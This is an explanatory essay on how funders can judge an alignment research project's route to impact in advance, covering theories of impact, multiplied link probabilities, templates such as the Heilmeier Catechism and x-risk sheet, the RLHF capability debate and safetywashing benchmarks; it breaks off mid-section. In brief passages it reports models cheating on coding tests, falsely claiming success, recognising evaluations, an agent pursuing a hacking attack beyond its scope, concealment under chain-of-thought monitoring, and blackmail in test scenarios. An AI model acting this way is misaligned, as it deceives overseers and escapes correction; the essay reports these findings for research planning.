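# Judging an alignment research project's route to impact before it runs

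## What it means to judge a project's route to impact in advance

AI alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes company procedures, standards and law. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as the problem of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The field's concerns go back to philosophical writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines smarter than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces how a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those concerns into a technical agenda.

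Much current alignment work falls into a few areas. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its answers. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer.

The researchers work in the safety teams of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), in universities, in nonprofit laboratories such as Redwood Research, and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Their money comes from foundations, government grants and the developers' own budgets, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI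 and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation as the next largest, with an expected $250 million. Governments and companies also pool funds, as in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

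Few people make these decisions, and they make them quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

### Output, outcome and impact

Ex ante assessment judges a project before anyone knows what it will find, while ex post assessment judges it afterwards. Here, the ex ante assessment is of the project's theory of impact, the stated chain of causes by which its result would reduce harm from AI. "Theory of change" is an older name for this, common in charities and development work. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students choosing a thesis topic, has them start from the change they want in the world and work backwards, asking at each step who would need to act differently and how certain that is.

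Suppose a team plans to build a test for whether a model behaves better when it recognises that someone is testing it. The output is the test, along with a paper and some code. The outcome is what others do differently because of it. For example, a frontier developer might run the test before a release, find a problem and hold the model back. The impact is the harm this prevents.

Any of these links can break while the one before it holds. The test may work, but no developer runs it. A developer may run it and learn nothing, because the next model recognises this test too. Or the developer's own staff may have been about to build the same test. In that case, the counterfactual (what would have happened had nobody funded the project) includes the same benefit, and the grant brought it forward by a few months at most. The impact can even be negative, if a model passes for the wrong reason and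 the developer releases it sooner as a result.

### Whether it will work, and whether that would matter

Whether the team can build such a test is a machine learning question, but whether the test would reduce harm depends on companies, incentives and the nature of the threat, so an expert on one question may have little to offer on the other.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked about tractability and importance separately. It listed 105 research areas, and 53 experts rated the ones they knew by how far they agreed, on five-point scales, with two statements. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion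 in losses. Eight areas rated as highly important did not look tractable on that budget, including securing the supply chain behind AI systems and drawing out what a model knows but does not report.

The survey is better evidence for that distinction than for any ranking. Its combined score multiplies an area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating. The top area, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 out of 25, based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. All but one of the experts found at least one area both important and tractable, but this is less striking because they were rating their own fields.

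There is also a gap in the importance question: it takes for granted that somebody implements the solution. A funder needs a separate estimate of that, the chance that a user (the person or body that must act on a result for it to have impact) really will act. Written out:

expected impact = P(technical success) × P(use, given success) × harm averted, given use

Here "harm averted" means harm averted compared with what would have happened without the project. Some invented figures show why the chance of use matters. A project with a 90% chance of working and a 5% chance of being used if it works has a 4.5% chance of changing anything. A project with a 30% chance of working and a 50% chance of being used if it works has a 15% chance. If both would avert the same harm, reviewers who look only at technical promise will fund the first project, even though the second has the higher expected impact.

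### Why this is harder than for a vaccine or a battery

The same formula applies to a vaccine or a battery, but the funder of either can eventually check the answer. Vaccine researchers count infections in two groups, and battery researchers charge and discharge a cell until it fails.

Alignment researchers have to show that a failure will not happen, and Navaie points out that nobody can ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be a catastrophe. Civil aviation works to a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but alignment lacks the failure statistics and well-defined failure modes that would make such a target meaningful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers want to know whether a deployed model takes a harmful action against its developers' intentions, but cannot safely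 deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers instead study proxies such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internals.

Researchers can still measure some misbehavior in current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers who aim to lower those rates can measure their progress, but they have not observed whether lower rates reveal anything about a later system that could do serious damage. These proxies are also getting worse in one respect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected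 before release.

Two reviewers can agree on everything an alignment project will find and still disagree on whether it helps, because researchers use "alignment" for different aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three of them in *Position*. Some researchers want a system that reliably does the task its user sets. Others want one that avoids worsening social ills such as discrimination or misinformation. A third group wants to prevent future systems from pursuing goals of their own and taking control. Progress on one aim can set back another. For example, training that reduces a model's false statements serves the first two aims, but it may also give the model a more accurate picture of its own situation, which would help a system that was trying to deceive its overseers.

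Reviewers may also disagree on how urgent the danger is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 42% of AI experts agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a five-point scale of agreement, the whole sample averaged 2.98 and the safety researchers averaged 1.86. The verdict on a project therefore depends partly on who reviews it.

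Impact is also hard to judge in advance because AI systems change quickly, whereas a battery chemist can count on lithium behaving the same way in five years. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had lengthened within a year from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. By the time a two-year project produces its result, the systems in use will be ones that nobody could describe when the applicant wrote the proposal. More capable systems also have more ways to go wrong, so a method that worked on older systems may not work on them.

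Finally, many alignment results have only a handful of possible users, whereas a good battery can find a buyer among many manufacturers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out how the company will manage serious risks from its most advanced models. Companies base release decisions partly on evaluations, so research can affect practice. But most of this risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, and a company could usually choose not to use a method it found slow or costly.

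### How a project can fail without anyone noticing

A project can go wrong even when other researchers cite the paper, a company adopts the tool, and the funder renews the grant. These are all outputs or outcomes rather than impact. Weak take-up is easy to spot by counting users, but a tool that people use and that makes no one safer looks, from outside, just like one that does make people safer.

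Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. They write mainly about research done by AI agents, but argue that both problems also arise in human research. In one, an individual result is wrong, typically because the researchers misjudged what a proxy shows about the behaviour they care about. In the other, each result is right but the researchers combine them wrongly. For example, three tests might each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they share an assumption and miss the model only when that assumption fails, all three miss it one time in ten. Someone who treated the tests as independent would then underestimate the chance of all three missing it by a factor of a hundred.

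Most sciences recover from errors like these because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. In alignment, an error might be exposed only when a dangerous system is deployed, which would be too late to correct it. This argument is strongest for systems that could cause a catastrophe, since ordinary use does expose faults in weaker ones.

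Independent checks could provide some of the evidence that experience cannot. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share could be as high as 28%. The count also misses checks made after publication, which a new paper can hardly cite. Nine of the ten papers seriously discussed their own limitations, but a funder reading them would find no sign that anyone else had checked the work.

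A project may also reach its goal but increase harm elsewhere. A system that does what its operator wants will also do what a malicious operator wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this effect as an open empirical question, and recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help people misuse AI.

### Requiring a route, or backing able people

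One response is that funders should refuse to pay for a project until the researchers have set out its route to impact. Effective Thesis warns against assuming that impact will "magically happen" once the research is done. Researchers may pick a problem that matters little, or produce good findings that never reach anyone who could act on them. Writing out each step from research to impact exposes such faults while the project is still easy to change, and gives critics a particular step to challenge. The case is stronger in alignment than in most fields, because events may never reveal the mistake afterwards. Funders also have no shared standard to use instead. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* notes that even the safety value of interpretability, one of the field's main lines of work, is still openly disputed.

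The opposing view is that research is too unpredictable to judge in advance, and that funders do better to find able people with promising ideas and leave them alone. Whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. They also argue that human judgement is systematically flawed when deciding which research directions deserve resources. If they are right, a panel that reads theories of impact may only be ranking plausible stories, and applicants will learn to write them.

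The requirement may also change what people study. Effective Thesis illustrates its method with a student who proposes a thesis on interpretability "because AI Safety is an important problem". In the improved version, the student compares safety protocols for deploying models and works with a named company to influence its internal policies. This theory of impact is much better, but the student is no longer studying interpretability.

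Some funders already give more weight to the person than to the project. According to Manifund, the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has €50 million to spend over three to seven years and funds individuals and young organisations rather than set projects. It asks applicants for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, 12 days after first speaking with him. Both funders still judge which work matters. The Berlin fund names the dangers it wants people to work on, and Coefficient Giving turns down good proposals to keep money for the grants it considers most important.

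The disagreement is over whether a funder can learn anything from a forecast made before the work starts that they couldn't learn from the researchers' ability. Backing able people and ignoring their forecasts makes sense where experiments soon eliminate bad ideas. In alignment, experiments may not catch the most important errors that quickly. Choosing able people is also a forecast, and in a field where nobody can measure impact, their track record consists of papers, users and earlier grants, all of which a failed project can have too.

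The unpredictability of research is a good reason not to hold researchers to the route they first wrote down, but a weaker reason not to ask for one, since they can mark the doubtful steps and revise the route as results come in. A project is harder to judge when an honest account of its route includes a step that nobody can yet fill in. For example, a team might want to understand how models form goals but be unable to name who would use the answer. A strict funder would reject that team, while one who funds people rather than specific projects might support it for five years.

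## Writing out the route from a result to a safer AI system

The usual advice is to write a theory of impact backwards. The author starts with a harm and finds a decision that would prevent it, then asks who makes that decision, what result would change their mind, and what experiment could produce that result. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change* calls this back-chaining. The opposite, forward-chaining, means starting with a project and looking for ways it could be useful.

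Researchers who start from a project they already like can nearly always find an argument that it will help. For this reason, a 2023 guide from Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start nonprofits, recommended working backwards from the goal. People then have to ask which activity the evidence favours before they settle on one.

### From the harm back to the experiment

An invented project can show how this works. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text can reveal a lot. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, quotes an AI agent from a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it too. A model's stated reasons may also leave out whatever actually drove its answer. Suppose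 a team asks for $600,000 over two years to build a test for such mismatches. Its route, starting from the harm, might look like this:

1. The harm is that a developer releases a coding agent that plants security flaws in its customers' software, and criminals exploit them.
2. The decision that would prevent it is to delay the release, or to let the agent write code only where a person checks it.
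3. The user is the developer's safety team, which advises on releases. At present it reads the agent's stated reasons, finds nothing alarming and advises going ahead.
4. The result that would change this advice is a test, with a known error rate, showing that this model's stated reasons leave out what drives its answers.
5. The experiment is to slip a hint towards a wrong answer into a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer and never mentions the hint, its stated reasons were incomplete.

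Any link in this chain could fail, so for each one the author writes down the assumption behind it, the evidence for it and an observation that would refute it. Looking for a refuting observation exposes claims that are compatible with anything that might happen, such as "Developers will become more aware of the problem." A better claim is "The safety team will run the test on its next model," which can turn out to be false by a known date.

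Doubtful links are easy to miss when the author merges them into one step. Charity Entrepreneurship's example is "government introduces and enforces regulation", which obscures the fact that a government may pass a rule and never enforce it. In research, the equivalent is "we publish the test and developers use it". Before a developer uses the test, someone there has to read the paper, understand it, think it matters and have the authority to change a procedure.

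Naming who acts at each step also helps. Charity Entrepreneurship prefers "parents bring children to immunization camps" to "children are brought to immunization camps", because mentioning the parents makes readers wonder why they might not go.

Effective Thesis recommends back-chaining for research with a well-defined goal, such as a vaccine against a particular disease, where the value of the work lies in answering specific questions. In a young field whose future problems are hard to predict, it suggests treating research as a way to build expertise, credibility and a community that can respond to whatever comes up. Forward-chaining may be more useful in such a field.

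An alignment team that studies how models form goals can write out the steps that lead forward from what it expects to learn and the steps that lead backward from the harm it worries about, then mark where steps are missing between the two.

### Two existing templates

The eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* come from George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, from 1975 to 1977. The agency still applies them to every proposed programme, and ARPA-H (2024), a US agency for health research, has adopted them too. In paraphrase:

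1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you expect it to work?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has succeeded?

These are good questions about the project itself. Requiring plain words makes it harder to hide a vague aim, and the exams make the team define success before it has results to defend. But the list covers little of what happens between the result and the benefit. The team with the invented project could answer "Who cares?" with "everyone who relies on AI-written code" and never mention the safety team that has to run the test. It could answer the question about risks by listing reasons the experiment might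 fail, without mentioning harm the test might do if it works. The list also has no question about whether someone else would soon do the same work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a template specifically for AI safety. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They borrow a formula from general risk analysis:

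risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs here only mean that the factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika match alignment research to hazard, monitoring to exposure, and robustness (the ability to withstand attacks and unusual conditions) to vulnerability. The invented test is a kind of monitoring. It doesn't make the model any less dangerous, so it can reduce harm only if someone acts on the results.

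The "x-risk sheet" is a questionnaire of 15 items. The first four ask how the work reduces existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, which background factors it affects indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. The next four are warning boxes that researchers tick if, for example, the results are fragile or the approach makes a system less capable or less profitable. Six more items cover whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and one of these asks researchers to argue against themselves by describing how their work could make the danger arrive sooner. The last item is for anything else.

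Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, a method that makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on worst-case distortions. They ticked the box for competitive pressure because the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and raises training costs. For such reasons, most image classifiers in real use were trained without it. Their answer correctly identified adoption as the weak link.

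The sheet has no items on cost, deadlines or tests of progress, all of which Heilmeier covered. It also has no place to name a user or give a probability. One item covers whether human-level AI might make the work obsolete, but none covers whether another team is about to publish the same result. Hendrycks and Mazeika's filled-in examples describe finished papers, whereas an applicant doesn't have results yet and can only guess whether they will be fragile.

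A funder could use Heilmeier's questions to assess the project and the x-risk sheet to assess the harm it aims to reduce, but would still have to ask who would need to act on the result to reduce that harm, and how likely each of them is to do so.

### Multiplying the links

The table gives invented probabilities for the invented project. Each one assumes that all the links above it have held.

| Link | Chance | Evidence the team might offer | What would refute it |
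|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | 0.4 | A pilot on two small models | The test misses most cases in models that the team has trained to conceal a known reason |
| It holds on newer models | 0.5 | Similar accuracy on three successive releases | Accuracy falls with each release, or new models stop writing out their reasoning |
| A developer adopts it | 0.3 | A safety team's written offer to try it | Nobody at any developer agrees to run it |
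| It changes a decision | 0.2 | Past cases in which a failed test delayed a release | Developers release models that fail similar tests |
| The change reduces harm | 0.5 | An analysis of the damage the model could have done | A rival releases an equally dangerous model the same month |

The chance that the whole route holds is the product:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006

This gives the project six chances in a thousand of reducing harm, although no single link looks hopeless. A funder who backed many such projects would spend $100 million for each one that reduced harm ($600,000 ÷ 0.006). That could still be a good use of money. O'Brien and colleagues' survey counted $10 billion in losses as severe harm. If a success made one such disaster one percentage point less likely, it would be worth $100 million and the funder would break even.

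Doubling the chance of adoption to 0.6 doubles the product to 0.012. Doubling the probability of any other link has the same effect, so the team should look for the link it can improve most with the least effort. Some links have more room to improve. Raising the chance that the test would change a decision to 1 would multiply the product by five, while raising the final link to 1 would only double it. The team might therefore gain more from asking a safety team what evidence would make it delay a release than from refining the method. The team also needs evidence for the adoption figure, such as how often developers take up outside work.

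The next step is to account for what would happen without the grant. If there is a 50% chance that another team would deliver the same result at the same time, the expected benefit of this grant halves, and the product falls to 0.003. If the other team would finish a year later, the grant still delivers the result a year sooner, which could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on which models developers release in that year.

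The estimates may be wrong. If every one is too high by a factor of 1.5, the true product is about 0.0008, and if every one is too low by the same factor, it is about 0.046. The cost per success could therefore be anywhere from $13 million to $760 million. Errors in different directions would partly cancel. If each estimate were equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, independently of the others, the true product would be about 0.004 or 0.009 five times in eight, and would reach one of the extremes only one time in 16. But if the same hopeful person makes all the estimates, the errors are likely to run in one direction.

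The product is too uncertain to justify ranking a project at 0.006 below one at 0.01. It can still show that a project is a poor bet even on generous estimates, and which link deserves a closer look, perhaps through a small pilot before the full grant.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The links depend on one another. Suppose the test has a 50% chance of holding on newer models, and a developer would adopt it 30% of the time if it held and never if it didn't. An expert asked only "Will a developer adopt this?" should then answer 0.15. Putting that 0.15 into the table counts the doubt about newer models twice and makes the product half what it should be. Each expert's question has to include the condition, as in "If the test holds on newer models, will a developer adopt it?"

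Dependence also matters across projects. A funder might back ten different ways of checking a model's stated reasons, each with a 50% chance of working on newer models. If developers switch to models that do not write out their reasoning, all ten fail.

Großmann's main argument, which concerns the last link, is that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. He says that a well-defined aim may be impossible to achieve or verify, and that a system that meets its aim can still do harm through its interactions with other systems and institutions. He cites research in which organisations of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. A safety team could therefore judge every agent it checks correctly and still misjudge what they do together. The last link needs its own evidence, although this does not show that it usually fails. Evidence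 for the method is often incomplete too. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, only four reported how the work held up in the worst case or under attack.

A project can also help by routes that nobody planned. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to require a direct link from a piece of research to a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, including feedback loops, so requiring a single chain of cause and effect excludes work on the other causes. Research can make safety features cheaper, lead a field to take a problem seriously, or provide a tested method for use in a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If AI is similar, research that nobody uses yet might shape a later system more than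 a patch that a developer adopts today.

Indirect routes are hard to judge because almost any project can claim to improve "safety culture". A funder can allow for them by writing out a separate chain of steps for each one and naming who acts at each step. In the invented project, a regulator might read the paper and require the test. If this route had an independent 0.004 chance of reducing harm, the chance that at least one route succeeds would rise from 0.006 to just under 0.01. Even a failed project might help, because if the team showed convincingly that no such test works, developers might stop treating stated reasons as evidence of safety.

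Finally, people can choose estimates that justify a project they already want. An applicant who raises each estimate by half writes 0.6, 0.75, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.75. None of these looks outrageous, yet the product is nearly eight times as high. Funders can make this harder by asking different people about different links, and by collecting the estimates before anyone knows how high the product needs to be. For example, a machine learning researcher can judge the method, and someone who has worked on releases can judge whether a test would change a decision.

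### Subtracting the harm

So far the sum has only a benefit side. A project can also cause harm, so the full sum is:

net expected impact = (chance of success × harm averted) − (chance of causing harm × harm caused)

In the invented project, a developer might respond to a failed test by training the model until it passes. Großmann cites research showing that training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can encourage concealment. The safety team would then trust an explanation that had become less reliable.

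The chance that a developer adopts a working test is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.06. If one adoption in 20 caused harm this way, the chance of harm would be 0.003. If that harm were as large as the harm a success would avert, it would cancel half the expected benefit, or all of it at one adoption in ten. A small risk can cancel this much because the harmful route requires a developer to adopt the test but doesn't require the test to improve a release decision.

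Another possible harm is that safety research makes AI more capable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. Alignment researchers have debated this at length in the case of RLHF, which trains models on human ratings. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can hardly work on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution, and that many later proposals need the same components. He also expected the effect on capabilities to be small, because few people work on safety, they are not trying to speed AI up, and imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well.

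A commenter disagreed, citing ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released shortly before. The commenter argued that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access and the public's late discovery of how good the models had become. The commenter put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release might bring it forward by one to four. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because this money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending does.

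The evidence was weak on both sides. OpenAI had made one version of its model by fine-tuning on the answers that reviewers rated highest, and the next version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. Another commenter pointed out that the two versions might also have had different training data. Then Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, Sydney, which the first commenter called economically unviable and took as a sign of how much RLHF mattered. But the commenter was guessing that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and others blamed poor training.

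One commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF had no net effect if other people would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters here, as it does in most of science and engineering. This is a good reply, but it applies to harm as much as to benefit. If developing RLHF early gave safety researchers a year's head start on harder problems, it may also have let companies start selling chatbots a year sooner.

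An assessment in advance could have caught the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika published their sheet in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT, and they warned in the same paper that training models on people's preferences across many tasks could make them generally more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. One of the sheet's six items on safety and capabilities is a box to tick if the work advances general capabilities, including "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions". Anyone proposing to develop RLHF would have had to tick it. But the dispute is about whether the effect was a matter of days or months, and the box doesn't record how large an effect would be.

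Later writers have not settled the question. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of alignment work, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities and helped the three leading companies push towards general intelligence in the name of safety. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more favourable to current methods. It argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Neither essay isolates the effect of RLHF, and nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without it.

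Adversarial training and RLHF show a tension in the table of links. Adversarial training made products worse and most companies did not use it, while RLHF made products better and spread widely, which is why its critics think it did harm. An applicant who argues that developers will adopt a method because it makes their models more useful should therefore raise the estimates of both adoption and harm.

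### Testing whether a safety measure tracks capability

Researchers can measure part of this route. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting a method's effect on a safety metric alongside its effect on general capabilities. If both rise, the method may have made the model no safer than ordinary progress would have.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how often safety measures have this problem. Safetywashing is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capabilities score, using the single direction along which models differed most. For chat models, that direction accounted for about 71% of the variation. They calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and the scores on each safety benchmark. A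 correlation of 1 means that more capable models always score as safer, and −1 means that they always score as less safe.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on overseeing strong models (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
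| Giving answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Whether a benchmark did so could depend on the metric. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with capability. Another measure, which leaves out a part of the Brier score that mostly reflects accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

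This gives a funder another reason to ask what would happen without the grant. If models get better at something as they become more capable, a grant to improve it may only bring the improvement a little sooner. Ren and colleagues suggest working on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. They also warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

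Ren and colleagues go further and reject back-chaining itself as a way to choose research problems. They set out plausible verbal arguments for and against several research areas, and found that these arguments were a poor guide to the correlations. Their results are good evidence against trusting a chain of reasoning alone, but weaker evidence against writing one, since a measured correlation is the kind of evidence that a link needs. Correlations also have limits. A company that trains more capable models may also spend more on safety, which would produce a high correlation even if capability did not improve safety. And as Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation does not mean that a benchmark measures anything useful.

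Those results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later findings have been mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general ability and their safety. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, models that followed instructions better were generally also safer, although the comparison excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights, found almost no safety gain within two model families. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score, where higher is safer.

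*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such findings disagree. The researchers ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The R-Judge score's correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to catching unsafe records and clearing safe ones, but 0.16 when it counted only clearing safe records. The second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models, before the researchers added more.

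R-Judge's official score has another flaw. A model that labels every record "unsafe" scores 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. With a share of 52.7%, that is 0.69, which beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Wang and colleagues also tested models in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information. The more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in these scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

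Whether safety tracks capability therefore depends on the measure and the set of models, so a funder cannot look up a general answer. To find the answer for one measure, the team with the invented project could put its hinted questions to 20 current models before asking for the full $600,000. If the more capable models already mention the hint more often, the problem may shrink without the grant. If they mention it less often, the need for the test is growing, and the 0.5 estimate that the test will still work on newer models deserves the closest scrutiny.

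## Deciding what kind of research the project is

How much of a project's route to impact a funder can fairly ask for depends on the kind of research. A team building a test can explain steps in the route that a team studying how models form goals cannot. Requiring every step from both encourages the second team to make things up, while excusing both lets the first skip questions it could have answered.

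### From a line to a square

The traditional way to class research is by its place in a sequence. In the linear model, innovation starts with basic research, goes on to applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, describes the model as one of the first frameworks for relating science to the economy and notes that nobody had documented exactly where it came from.

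Its best-known advocate was Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research and set out a plan for peacetime science in a 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Stokes recounts in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush claimed scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that this research sets the pace of technological improvement. Bush also warned that applied research would drive out pure research if people mixed the two. On this view, a funder who asks a basic researcher for a route to impact is damaging the research that produces impact. The view also suited scientists, who wanted to keep the government's money after the war without the government's control.

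Donald Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, argued that the separation between basic and applied research was false. Louis Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level because wine was spoiling, sheep were dying of anthrax and people were dying of rabies. He belongs at both ends of a line from basic to applied, so Stokes replaced the line with two axes, one for whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and one for whether considerations of use inspire it.

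| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr's model of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur's work on microbes) |
| **Does not seek it** | Left unnamed, though Stokes says it is not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison's electric light) |

A purely applied researcher gives up chances at basic discoveries, as Edison did. He heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an odd effect, wrote it down and went back to work on lighting. Stokes cites a historian's remark that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect.

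Stokes also points out that science often follows technology. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for explaining the physics of surfaces that scientists had never seen until General Electric and other firms manufactured them. Much alignment research resembles Langmuir's because it studies manufactured objects. A researcher who wants to know why a language model lies is studying something that a company already sells, so even fundamental work on language models starts closer to a use than Bohr's work on the atom did.

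Stokes wrote about national science policy, but his two questions can also help a reviewer decide what to ask of a proposal. Someone in Edison's position knows what the product is for and can describe the whole route. Someone in Pasteur's position can describe the practical problem and the gap in knowledge that keeps people from solving it, but not yet the solution. Someone in Bohr's position has no use in mind, so any route they describe would be made up.

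Critics have objected that these categories depend on motives. *RIP*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a researcher's motive at the time is a poor guide to where the work leads. It traces six Nobel Prizes in physics, from the transistor to optical fibre, in which inventions and discoveries led to one another over about 50 years. An online review of Stokes's *Pasteur's Quadrant*, which has the same title as the book, adds that a project usually has one aim at a time and switches between them. Pasteur's work on fermentation began as an attempt to improve wine, beer and vinegar, and turned into a discovery about how microbes live without air.

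These are good objections to applying the scheme to past research. They matter less when a funder is judging a proposal, because the project's aim is one of the few things the funder can examine before it runs. A commenter on the review made the same point. The more serious problem for a funder is that anyone can claim a motive, for example by adding a sentence about safety to a proposal in pure mathematics. The funder therefore also needs tests that depend on the state of the field.

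### When a funder can set a target

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, copied its methods from DARPA. Its program managers choose a technical problem, pick the projects and steer them while they run. Azoulay, Fuchs and two colleagues had all taken part in an official review of ARPA-E, so they knew the agency well but were not outsiders. Their paper, *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), gives three conditions under which a field suits this way of working.

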